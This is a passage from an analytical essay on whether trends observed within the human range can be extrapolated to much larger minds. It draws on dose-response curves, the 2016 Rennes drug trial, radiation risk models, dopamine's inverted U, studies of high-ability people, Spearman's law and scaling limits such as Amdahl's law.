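The saturating curve levels off at 100, while the inverted U peaks at a dose of 7.5 and then falls. They are almost identical between doses of 4 and 6, and a straight line through either set of results predicts about 125 at a dose of 20. At that dose, the saturating curve reaches only 80, and the inverted U falls to −100, which is worse than no dose. If the researcher had tested the inverted U at 7 and 8 instead, both results would have been 56, and the dose would have seemed not to matter.

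### The saturating curve in numbers

Pharmacologists usually write the saturating curve as

E = Emax × D^h / (EC50^h + D^h)

Emax is the largest effect the drug can have, EC50 is the dose that produces half of it, and h sets how steep the curve is. The example above has an Emax of 100, an EC50 of 5 and an h of 1. Changing h to 4 gives a much steeper curve:

| Dose | Dose ÷ EC50 | Effect if h = 1 | Effect if h = 4 |
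|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.0 | under 0.001 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 33 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 2 | 67 | 94 |
| 500 | 100 | 99 | over 99.99 |

When the Hill coefficient h is 1, doubling a dose far below EC50 almost doubles the effect, from 1.0% to 2.0% of the maximum. Doubling a dose equal to EC50 raises the effect from 50% to 67%, and doubling a dose 100 times EC50 raises it only from 99.0% to 99.5%. The dose has to increase 81-fold to raise the effect from 10% to 90% of the maximum. When h is 4, the dose only has to triple, so a steep saturating curve can look like a threshold.

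Human working memory varies much less than that. In the coloured-squares experiment, the best performer held only 2.7 times as much as the worst. If reasoning followed this curve with h = 1 and an EC50 of three squares, the participants would range from 37% to 62% of the maximum effect. A person who held three squares would be at 50%, so a thousandfold increase in capacity could at most double the effect. If the EC50 were 300 squares, the participants would range from 0.6% to 1.6%, and the same increase would multiply the effect for that person by about 92. Which forecast is right depends on where people are on the curve.

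### The Rennes drug trial

In January 2016, one healthy volunteer died and four others developed neurological symptoms in a drug trial in Rennes, France. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, mainly to treat pain, and the research company Biotrial was testing it in people for the first time. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals.

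*Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016), by the French drug regulator ANSM, lists the doses. Eight groups each took a single dose of 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 100 mg. Four more groups each took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg every day for ten days. In each group, six people received the drug and two a placebo. The regulator received no reports of serious harm from any of these groups. On 6 January, a new group started on 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one member went to hospital and later fell into a coma and died.

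The 50 mg daily dose was half the largest single dose, so it would not have seemed extreme. By the fifth day the total was 250 mg, only a quarter more than the 200 mg that people on 20 mg a day had taken over ten days. Measured by daily dose and number of days, 50 mg for five days was inside the convex hull of the combinations that volunteers had already tolerated, because a line from 100 mg for one day to 20 mg for ten days passes through about 64 mg at five days. But the total dose was above the observed range. Whether the trial had extrapolated depends on which measure of the dose matters, and nobody knew that in advance.

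The regulator's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (ANSM, 2016) offers an explanation. Animal studies had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely, but in the volunteers 0.25 mg blocked about half of it and 5 mg almost all of it. A 50 mg dose could therefore block almost no more FAAH, but it could affect other enzymes. The drug blocked some of these at 50 to 100 times the concentration it needed for FAAH, whereas for a similar Pfizer drug the ratio was around 14,000.

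The Emax formula shows roughly how this could happen. Suppose h is 1 and the drug blocks half of FAAH at 0.25 mg and half of some other enzyme at 25 mg. Raising the dose from 5 to 50 mg would increase the intended blocking of FAAH only from 95% to 99.5%, but it would increase the unintended blocking of the other enzyme from 17% to 67%.

The committee also thought the drug had probably built up in the brain. At high doses, the body seemed to reach the limit of how fast it could remove the drug. If that limit were 40 mg a day, for example, 20 mg a day would never build up, and a single dose of 100 mg would be gone within three days. But 50 mg a day would leave another 10 mg behind every day. Blood levels in the 50 mg group were still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses.

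According to the committee, the harm appeared at a particular dose "as if something gave way or swung suddenly". It could not say exactly what had happened, or why animals given far higher doses had not suffered the same damage. It found nothing in the animal studies that should have ruled out a human trial, although *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* notes that animals showed unsteadiness and weakness even below toxic doses. *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions* reports that later research found this drug had unique effects on other targets, which probably caused the damage.

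### Radiation at low doses

Radiation protection extrapolates in the other direction. Studies of atomic-bomb survivors show that high doses cause cancer, but regulators have to set limits for the much lower doses that workers and the public receive. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) puts the average American's exposure at about 6.2 millisieverts (mSv) a year, half from natural sources and half from medical imaging. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows its licensees to add at most 1 mSv a year to the exposure of a member of the public.

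The NRC relies on the *linear no-threshold model*, under which cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small. The model is hard to test at low doses because, as the radiation researcher David Brenner points out in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway. Suppose that 1,000 mSv caused 10,000 extra cancers among 100,000 people. Four models that agree at that dose give very different numbers lower down:

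| Model | 1,000 mSv | 100 mSv | 10 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Linear-quadratic (part rises with the dose, part with its square) | 10,000 | 460 | 41 |
| Purely quadratic | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Threshold at 100 mSv | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the linear model were true, a study would need about 390 exposed and 390 unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra cancers from a dose of 1,000 mSv. It would need about 38,000 people in each group at 100 mSv and 3.8 million at 10 mSv.

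Critics of the model point to the lack of observed harm at low doses. According to Reason, a July 2025 review by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, takes a similar view. But most studies would fail to find a significant effect at these doses even if the linear model were true, so this is weak evidence against it. Critics also cite evidence that cells repair the damage from low doses. This is a reason to expect a threshold, though repair would have to be practically perfect to reduce the risk to zero.

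The survivors' data are a more serious problem for the straight line. The nuclear-power advocate Devanney, in *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, quotes a 2017 analysis that found significant upward curvature in the survivors' cancer risk (p = 0.03). Among men, a linear-quadratic curve fitted no better than a purely quadratic one. If risk curves upward, a straight line drawn down from high doses overestimates the risk at low ones. In the invented figures above, the overestimate at 10 mSv is about 2.5-fold if the true curve is linear-quadratic and 100-fold if it is purely quadratic. Neither curve has a threshold, however. The curve may also have a different shape for workers, who receive their doses over years, because the survivors received theirs almost at once.

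The linear model is favored partly because nobody has shown a better one. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon it, in which the petitioners argued that low doses might even be beneficial. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* quotes the NRC as saying that there was no convincing evidence of a threshold and that the model gave a sound basis for "conservative" regulation, which errs on the side of safety. The National Academy of Sciences and other advisory bodies also support the model, and a 2018 review of the epidemiological evidence recommended keeping it for radiation protection.

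An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider the model, along with the rule that exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop the rule but keep the linear model, having concluded that current evidence does not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. Public comments closed on 31 August, and Texas Public Radio reports that the new rules could take effect early in 2027.

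The NRC's reasoning does not apply to forecasts about larger minds. A regulator can choose the straight line, even if it isn't the best estimate, because overestimating a cancer risk is the safer mistake. It is not obvious whether overestimating or underestimating a future mind is safer. Extrapolating to low doses is also easier because the estimate lies between the observed data and a known point at zero, where radiation adds no cancers, while an estimate above the human range has no known point above it. If the true number of added cancers at 10 mSv is between zero and the linear figure, the linear model is wrong by at most 100 cancers in 100,000 people.

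### Dopamine and working memory

The effect of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, on working memory follows an inverted U. *Dose-Dependent Regulation on Prefrontal Neuronal Working Memory by Dopamine D1 Agonists* (Yang, Kocher and colleagues, 2022) describes how low doses of drugs that activate one type of dopamine receptor improve working memory, while high doses eliminate the improvement. *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* reports that blocking these receptors in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, impaired monkeys' working memory. Activating the receptors could also impair working memory.

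If people start at different points on such a curve, the same drug will help some and harm others. In *Paradoxical dopaminergic drug effects in extraversion*, Wacker and colleagues gave people sulpiride, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, and tested them on n-back tasks. On a placebo, people who scored high on one aspect of extraversion responded faster than people who scored low. The drug slowed the high scorers and sped up the low scorers, which reversed the difference.

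Suppose that a person with dopamine level D scores 15D − D², the inverted U in the first table. Someone at level 4 scores 44, and someone at level 8 scores 56. A drug that adds three units raises the first person's score to 56 and lowers the second's to 44. Because one gains 12 points and the other loses 12, a trial that averaged them would find no effect. Comparing the two people before they took the drug would be just as misleading. Their scores differ by 12 points over four units, or three points per unit, and extending that line to level 11 predicts a score of 65, which is 21 points too high.

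A similar problem may affect real trials. *The effects of dopamine on digit span in Parkinson's disease* tested whether medication helped patients repeat strings of digits, and in one analysis found an improvement only after dividing the patients by baseline working memory.

The inverted U is also hard to disprove when researchers bring it in after seeing the results, which *Paradoxical dopaminergic drug effects* notes they often do. If a drug helps one group and harms another, they can always place the groups on opposite sides of a peak. To test the idea, they would have to measure each person's dopamine level first and predict who would benefit. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* cites two small brain-imaging studies that found higher dopamine production in people with greater working memory capacity, and calls for larger studies.

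There may also be no single curve. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* proposes a "family" of curves in place of one inverted U. It points out that rats do worse on a memory task when a drug blocks one type of dopamine receptor throughout the body, but blocking that receptor only in the prefrontal cortex did not impair them on a nearly identical task. The harm from too little dopamine may therefore arise elsewhere in the brain. *Compensatory neural mechanisms in cognitively unimpaired Parkinson disease* adds that the effect of dopamine varies with the difficulty of the task.

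These findings show that a parameter closely tied to reasoning can have a best value within the range of living people, so the direction of an effect in one group does not reliably predict its direction in another. They do not show that increasing working memory capacity beyond some point harms reasoning. Dopamine affects how well the brain uses its memory, and too much dopamine could be harmful even if extra storage never was.

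### Raising a cognitive parameter in steps

When a drug's dose-response curve is unknown, researchers start with a dose they expect to be harmless, increase it in steps and look at the results before each new step. The Rennes trial began at about 1/400 of the highest dose that had caused no harm in animals, but its later steps were less careful. Most of the repeated doses were double the one before, but the last increase, from 20 to 50 mg, was 2.5-fold. ANSM's committee thought the steps should have become smaller towards the top, where the danger was greater. When Biotrial chose the 50 mg dose, its latest measurements of how the body processed repeated doses came from the 10 mg group, so it could not see that the drug was starting to build up.

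Nobody can raise a person's working memory capacity in this way, since training has not clearly enlarged it. Engineers might be able to do this kind of thing with software, as in Bostrom's example of adding neurons to a brain emulation. If they doubled the parameter at each step, ten steps would increase it roughly a thousandfold, and each prediction would cover only a factor of two. Researchers would also need a test hard enough to register improvement at every step, and time for slow effects to appear. The harm in Rennes took five days to appear, and the children in Mainz who trained their working memory showed no gain in reasoning until months later.

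A stopping rule fixes in advance which results will end a trial. The rule in the Rennes trial required severe reactions in four of the eight volunteers before dosing would stop. The morning after the first volunteer went to hospital, Biotrial gave the others a sixth dose, which France's social affairs inspectorate later criticised, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016). For an enlarged mind, a clear fall in reasoning scores would be an obvious reason to stop. An increase in the parameter that brings no gain is harder to interpret, because the curve may have levelled off or the parameter may not yet have reached a threshold.

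Pharmacologists can also measure the mechanism directly. At 5 mg, the drug blocked nearly all of the volunteers' FAAH, and the committee thought this result should have led Biotrial to revise its plan to go up to 100 mg. The equivalent for memory would be a measure of how much of its added capacity a mind uses while solving a problem. If the mind used no more memory after a doubling, further doublings would be unlikely to help with problems of that kind, though they could still have side effects. Psychologists have no such measure for people, but one might be easier to obtain for software, because engineers can record its internal states.

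Even a carefully measured curve may apply only to the mind that researchers tested. In the dopamine example, three extra units helped one person and harmed another. An engineer who improved one system by doubling its memory would have to start again with small steps on a system with a different design or starting point.

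## Returns to ability near the top of the human range

If the benefits of greater ability level off somewhere beyond the human range, they may already be starting to level off among the most able people. Researchers have looked for this by comparing people's scores on cognitive tests in youth with their later degrees, patents and earnings. These studies can show whether the well-studied relation between general cognitive ability and such outcomes stays linear up to the highest scores in the data, but not what a larger working memory would do.

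### Across the whole population

*Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* describes a claim that the benefits of ability plateau at an IQ of around 120, or 1.33 SDs above average. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested such claims in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. The studies measured ability in youth and recorded occupational, educational, health and social outcomes later.

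Brown and colleagues compared a straight line with a curve for each outcome. On average, the line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variance, depending on the outcome, or correlations of about 0.04 to 0.51. The curve explained only another 0.1%. They found no threshold above which ability stopped helping, and no sign that it did harm.

But an average over everyone is insensitive to what happens at the top, where there are few people. Suppose an outcome rises by half an SD for each SD of ability and then stops rising completely. The table shows the most that any curve could add to the straight line, if ability follows a normal distribution:

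| Plateau begins at | People above it, out of 48,558 | Extra variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| +1.33 SDs (IQ 120) | about 4,400 | 0.6% |
| +2 SDs (IQ 130) | about 1,100 | 0.13% |
| +3 SDs (IQ 145) | about 66 | 0.005% |

The average of 0.1% is evidence against a plateau at an IQ of 120, at least for outcomes that depend strongly on ability. But a complete plateau starting at an IQ of 130 would be about as hard to notice as the curvature that Brown and colleagues reasonably dismissed as too small to matter.

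### Within the top one per cent

To study ability near the top of the range, researchers have to find many very able people and give them a test hard enough to tell them apart. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971, gave the SAT to 12- and 13-year-olds. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that the SAT was designed for high-school students, so it could distinguish among exceptional younger students.

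Lubinski and Benbow (*Intellectual Precocity*, 2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their combined mathematical and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, 13.2% of the top quarter had a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and about 1% of the general population. In the top quarter, 10.5% had incomes in the national top 5%, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter. Similar differences remained when researchers accounted for education level and university quality.

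On a normal distribution, the bottom quarter of the top 1% averages about 2.4 SDs above the population mean, and the top quarter about 3.1. The patent rate nearly tripled between these two groups, so a plateau at an IQ of 120 is hard to defend. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no ability threshold at all.

The figures are less informative about the shape of the relation, because a rare achievement can become much more common as ability rises even when the relation is a straight line. Suppose that inventiveness rises by 0.3 SDs for each SD of ability, and that the most inventive 1% of people obtain patents. The share with patents would be 0.7% at average ability, 1.7% at +1 SD, 3.5% at +2 and 6.7% at +3, roughly doubling each time. This line predicts 4.5% for the bottom quarter of the SMPY group and 7.2% for the top. A levelling curve with the same initial slope, like the tanh curve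 used earlier, predicts 4.4% and 6.8%. With about 575 people in each quarter, chance error is around one percentage point, so the study could not distinguish the line from the curve. The actual figure for the top quarter was 13.2%, above both predictions, which suggests that the relation may steepen there.

Above this level, the evidence is mixed. Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University. Such a group should average nearly +4 SDs on the ability that qualified them. In these groups, 44% and 37% respectively earned doctorates, compared with about 24% of SMPY participants in the top 1% for mathematics. But 15% and 9% held patents, which is not clearly higher than the 13.2% in the top quarter of the top 1%. Many of them qualified through verbal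 ability and were more likely to write books or practise law than to invent things, so their patent rates may have little to do with diminishing returns.

### Ability among top earners

The best-known evidence for a plateau is *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which compared the military conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages over eleven years around the age of 40. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau. For example, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023).

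This result need not conflict with the SMPY findings, because it answers a different question. Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able people at each wage are, while forecasting how a more capable mind would do requires knowing how well people at each level of ability do. In a hypothetical population, 10,000 people are at +1 SD, of whom 10% earn high wages and another 1% earn top wages. A further 100 people are at +3 SDs, of whom 50% earn high wages and another 4% earn top wages. The high earners are then 1,000 people from the first group and 50 from the second, with an average ability of +1.10 SDs. The top earners are 100 people from the first group and 4 from the second, with an average of +1.08 SDs. Average ability is slightly lower among the top earners, even though people at +3 SDs are four times as likely as people at +1 SD to earn top wages.

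Luck can produce this pattern. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post about the study, describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. Moderately skilled people far outnumber extremely skilled ones, so the lucky among them make up most of the top performers.

The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary analysis of similar Finnish records, found no plateau. Among Finnish men, average ability kept rising with earnings and rose faster near the top. The average man in the top 1% of earners scored at the 80th percentile of the ability test, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö also examined how earnings vary with ability, which is the relation that matters for a forecast. Average earnings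 rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly faster above that.

Terviö could not explain why Sweden and Finland differ. Top earners in one country may receive more of their income as capital gains, which wage records leave out. Or some future top earners in Sweden may have made little effort on the test. Swedish men took it before military service and Finnish men during it, so the Swedish data include men who never served. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the Swedish results may not apply to other countries, to women or to other kinds of ability.

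Earnings also depend on the careers people choose. If many people at +3 SDs become mathematicians and many at +1.5 become corporate lawyers, earnings may level off even though the mathematicians are better at solving problems. Selection for entry can distort comparisons within an elite profession, as it did among the Belgian medical students.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability that the tests all seem to draw on *general intelligence*, or g. Those who forecast that a mind will be "more intelligent" in general usually assume that different mental abilities will continue to rise together. In 1927 Charles Spearman suggested that these abilities might be less closely linked among more able people, an idea now known as *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*.

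*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and analysed their scores on seven other tests. A single common component accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If every pair of tests correlated equally, these figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26.

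Most of the evidence supports the law. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017), a meta-analysis of 408 studies spanning a hundred years, found support for it. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review of 51 studies with 264,300 participants, found that the results mostly supported it in both children and adults, and concluded that the effects were large enough to matter in practice.

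One exception is *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007), which reports on British twins tested at ages seven, nine and ten. The common component was always stronger in the less able half, but the difference was mostly too small to be statistically significant. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) still calls the evidence inconclusive.

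Some of the pattern may also come from problems that lower people's test scores, such as illness or low motivation. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test-takers affected by such problems to varying degrees, and the simulated data appeared to follow Spearman's law. A child who is ill on the day of the tests may do badly on all of them, which makes scores on different tests correlate more strongly among low scorers. Abilities probably do become somewhat less correlated at higher levels, but how much is uncertain.

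The effect on a forecast depends on why the correlations weaken. If abler people are more specialised, there is more scatter around the trend but its slope may be unchanged, so a forecast would be right on average but less reliable for any one mind. If g contributes less to performance at higher levels, the slope is shallower there, and a straight line overestimates performance. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes a test for this second possibility that adds the square of g to the model. A negative coefficient on the squared term means that each further unit of g improves test scores by less than the one before.

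In the Irish example, high scorers averaged about 1.6 SDs above low scorers in verbal reasoning, and the typical correlation between tests was 0.09 lower among them. If the correlation kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about +5.5 SDs, and "general intelligence" would no longer describe anything the tests had in common. There is no good reason to trust either this extrapolation or the one that predicts ever-higher reasoning scores so far out.

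*Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* suggests that if g matters less among abler people, as Spearman's law predicts, narrower abilities such as working memory might predict their academic achievement better. A weaker g would therefore not mean that working memory had stopped helping.

### Test ceilings and sparse data

A test that is too easy can make a straight relation between ability and outcomes look curved. A ceiling on the outcome measure makes the relation seem to level off at the top, while a ceiling on the ability test makes it seem to steepen. Suppose the highest possible score on the ability test is +2 SDs. People at or above that level all score +2, but their ability averages about +2.4. With a slope of 0.5, their average outcome is 1.2 instead of the 1.0 expected from their score.

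The Swedish and Finnish armies both summarise ability on a nine-point scale, with steps of half an SD. As originally defined, the top score covers everyone above about +1.75 SDs, so men at +2 and +4 get the same score. Terviö avoided this problem by using more detailed scores, which barely changed the shape of the relationship between ability and earnings. He found that earnings rose at the top of the ability range, even though his records replaced each year's top 1% of wages with the median of that group, which could have hidden the rise.

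SMPY's harder test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lubinski and Benbow point out that nearly all the participants would have reached the maximum score if they had taken the same tests at 17 or 18. Some of the most able reached it even before they were 13.

Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. If 90% of the variance in test scores reflects real differences in ability, people who score +4 SDs have an average true ability of only +3.6, because more of them were lucky than unlucky. If errors are normally distributed and equally large for everyone, they flatten the line relating scores to outcomes evenly. Errors that are larger for some people, such as those who make no effort, can bend the line.

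The greatest difficulty is that extremely able people are rare. On a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is above +3 SDs, one in 32,000 is above +4 and one in 3.5 million is above +5. A random sample of 100,000 people would include about three above +4. Screening can find more of them, as SMPY did. But only about 2,300 people in a world population of eight billion would be above +5, and no test has been normed on enough of them to rank them reliably.

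### From +3 SDs to +5 and +50

No study has established that the relation is perfectly straight up to +3 SDs, but suppose one had. This would rule out a bend below +3 and leave open where above it a bend might come. How much it raises confidence further out therefore depends on what one assumed beforehand. The table gives the probability that the line is still straight at +5 and +50 SDs under three simple assumptions, all of which take it to be straight up to +1:

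| Assumption about the first bend | +5 SDs, before and after the finding | +50 SDs, before and after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in each doubling of distance from 1 to 1,000 SDs | 77% → 91% | 43% → 52% |
| Equally likely in each doubling of distance from 1 to 100 SDs | 65% → 85% | 15% → 20% |
| Each doubling of distance halves the chance that the line is still straight | 20% → 60% | 2% → 6% |

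At +5 SDs, the line is more likely than not to be straight under all three assumptions. At +50 SDs, the probability that it is straight ranges from 6% to 52% depending on the assumption, and the finding raises that probability by at most nine percentage points. Anyone who is confident about a mind at +50 SDs must therefore be relying mostly on something other than the human data.

The error from a wrong extrapolation also grows with distance, as in the earlier examples. With a slope of 0.5, a forecast that missed a plateau starting at +3 SDs would be too high by 1 SD at +5 SDs and by 23.5 SDs at +50 SDs.

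## Regime change

A *regime change* is a switch to a different governing mechanism when a parameter passes some value, so that the old relation no longer holds. Anyone who extends the human trend to a much larger mind assumes there is no regime change in between. One may have occurred in the Rennes drug trial, at the daily dose above which the drug began to build up in the volunteers' bodies.

### What counts as a regime change

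A relation can change slope without a change of regime. The saturating dose-response curve levels off, but a researcher who knew the constants in its formula exactly could use the same formula at any dose. After a regime change, better estimates of the constants would not help, because the formula leaves out the mechanism that now dominates.

A jump in results can also come from the scoring method. If a school passes everyone with at least 50 marks, a pupil who improves from 49 to 51 goes from failing to passing, though their ability has barely changed. The jump disappears if the school reports marks instead.

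Being wrong about a curve is not evidence of a regime change either. In *On Being the Right Size*, the biologist Haldane (1928) complained that people still believed a flea as large as a man could jump a thousand feet. A flea can jump about two feet and a man about five. A heavier animal needs more energy to jump, but its muscles also supply more, so jump height hardly depends on size. The same mechanism operates in fleas and people, and people who predict a thousand feet wrongly assume that jump height grows in proportion to body size. Similarly, not knowing how reasoning ability changes beyond the human range is no reason to expect a regime change there.

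### Weight and strength

The oldest example of a regime change concerns the size of bodies. Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling* reprints the opening of Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), in which three men discuss a Venice shipyard worker's remark that the yard used larger supports to launch a big ship than a small one because a big ship could break under its own weight. One of the three objects that geometry is the same at every size, so a large machine with the same proportions as a small one should be just as sturdy. Galileo's spokesman, Salviati, answers that a larger machine of the same material and proportions is always weaker for its size.

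The reason is that weight depends on volume, while the strength of a bone under a direct load depends on the area of its cross-section. Making a body k times as tall, wide and thick multiplies its weight by k³ and the cross-section of its bones by k², so each square inch of bone carries k times the load:

| Height | Weight | Cross-section of bone | Load per square inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 1.33 times |
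| 2 times | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |

According to Haldane, the human thigh-bone breaks under about ten times a person's weight. A giant ten times as tall as a man would therefore break his thighs whenever he took a step.

Measurements of healthy people would not show that the giant's bones would break. Someone two metres tall is 1.33 times the height of someone 1.5 metres tall. If their proportions are the same, each square centimetre of the taller person's bone carries 1.33 times the load, which is far below the breaking point. Taller people take longer strides, and extending a straight line through their measurements would predict a stride for the giant about ten times as long as a man's. A larger or more careful study of strides would not reveal the problem, because bone strength has no effect on stride until the bone fails.

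A different design can escape the limit. In *Two New Sciences*, Salviati says that a giant would need either a harder material for his bones or much thicker ones. Whales can be far larger than elephants because water supports their weight. Haldane argues more generally that a large change in size always brings a change of form. Insects, for example, take in air through tiny tubes, and oxygen spreads along these too slowly to reach tissue more than about a quarter of an inch away, so hardly any insects are more than half an inch thick. Land crabs, which carry oxygen in their blood, grow much larger.

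An enlarged mind could face a similar mismatch if the work of using its memory grew faster than the memory itself. Three items form three pairs, but 3,000 items form about 4.5 million. If a mind had to compare every item with every other, storing a thousand times as many items would require about 1.5 million times as many comparisons. Even with a thousand times the processing speed, it would need about 1,500 times as long to work through a full memory. A mind that could find the relevant items without comparing them all would avoid most of this work, but it would then differ in form, in Haldane's sense, as well as in size.

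### Bottlenecks

Suppose that a person working on a problem spends half the time reworking intermediate results they have forgotten and the other half thinking of possible rules. Unlimited storage could eliminate only the first half, so it would at most double the person's speed.

Amdahl's law, which the first section applied to computer processors, gives the general result. If storage limits a fraction f of the solving time, and extra storage makes that part n times as fast, the person solves the whole problem faster by a factor of

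1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

| Share of time that storage limits (f) | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) made the original argument without equations. About 40% of the instructions computers carried out were for managing data, and this work apparently had to happen in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Machines working in parallel could therefore raise total output by at most five to seven times.

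Amdahl's formula alone describes a smooth bend. The change is more abrupt when two stages run at the same time and the slower one sets the pace. In a workshop where one person cuts the parts for 10 chairs an hour and another can assemble 30, output rises in proportion to cutting speed until it reaches 30 chairs an hour. After that, faster cutting makes no difference. Someone who had only seen the workshop produce between 10 and 20 chairs an hour would see a straight line and no sign that output would level off at 30.

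Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) showed that the ceiling applies only if the problem stays the same size. Amdahl's formula allows a program with 0.4% sequential work to run about 200 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times for three physics calculations in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was sequential. His team had used the extra processors to run larger simulations, for example with a finer grid. The sequential part took about as long as before, while the amount of parallel work grew with the number of processors. If s is the sequential share of the running time on a machine with N processors, a single processor would need s + (1 − s) × N times as long to solve the same enlarged problem, which grows without limit as N increases.

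A reasoning test of fixed difficulty could therefore make extra memory look nearly useless. A mind with a thousand times the memory of a person might finish a matrix problem only twice as fast, yet solve problems with hundreds of interacting parts that no person could attempt.

### Thresholds

Extra capacity can also matter more than the trend suggests. A mind that can hold only four items at once cannot solve a problem that requires holding five. Suppose a test has ten problems that require three items, ten that require four and 200 that require five. People who can hold four items solve ten more problems than people who can hold three, so extrapolating the trend gives a gain of ten from a fifth item, but the actual gain is 200.

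Halford, Wilson and Phillips argued in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998) that people do have a limit of this kind, on the number of variables they can relate at once. Choosing a restaurant by how much money you have relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, there are three. If hunger changes the effect of both, there are four, and you cannot work out the effect of any one without considering the others.

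In one survey, 30 academics and graduate students, all experienced with statistics, named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said an interaction between two causes, 14 said three and six said four. Counting the outcome, the most common answer amounts to four variables. The survey relied on people's own estimates, but the experiment in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) measured performance. Participants who interpreted graphs of interactions were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The researchers again put the limit at about four variables.

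This limit concerns relating items, whereas the coloured-squares task tests only whether people can retain them. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that the two limits are related, which would connect the threshold to working memory capacity. Even so, adding storage might not move the threshold very far. In one type of neural network that Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss, each item is a list of n numbers, and representing a relation among k items takes about n^(k+1) units. If n is 10, relating four items takes 100,000 units and each additional item multiplies that number by ten, so a network a thousand times larger could relate only seven.

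One objection is that people understand many things with more than four variables, partly by grouping several variables into one. Velocity depends on distance and time, but a driver can treat it as a single number on a dial. A physics student can use velocity to define acceleration, and acceleration to define force, without relating more than four things at once. People also split problems into steps and work through the steps one at a time.

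Halford and colleagues accept all of this, but they point out that grouping and splitting have limits. Someone who treats velocity as one number can no longer see how it changes when distance rises and time falls, unless they unpack it again. Grouping also takes experience with the material, and splitting a problem into steps requires a plan, which may itself depend on seeing how the parts fit together. They illustrate the difficulty of finding the steps with a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The arithmetic is easy once you see that Friday must be three days from today, so tomorrow is Wednesday.

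Some relations cannot be split without losing information. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. You can store this as two simpler lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game took place, and recover every fact from them. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. Once you add soccer at the school to the second list, you can no longer tell from the lists that John didn't play soccer there. To record the facts correctly, you have to keep person, game and place together in one list.

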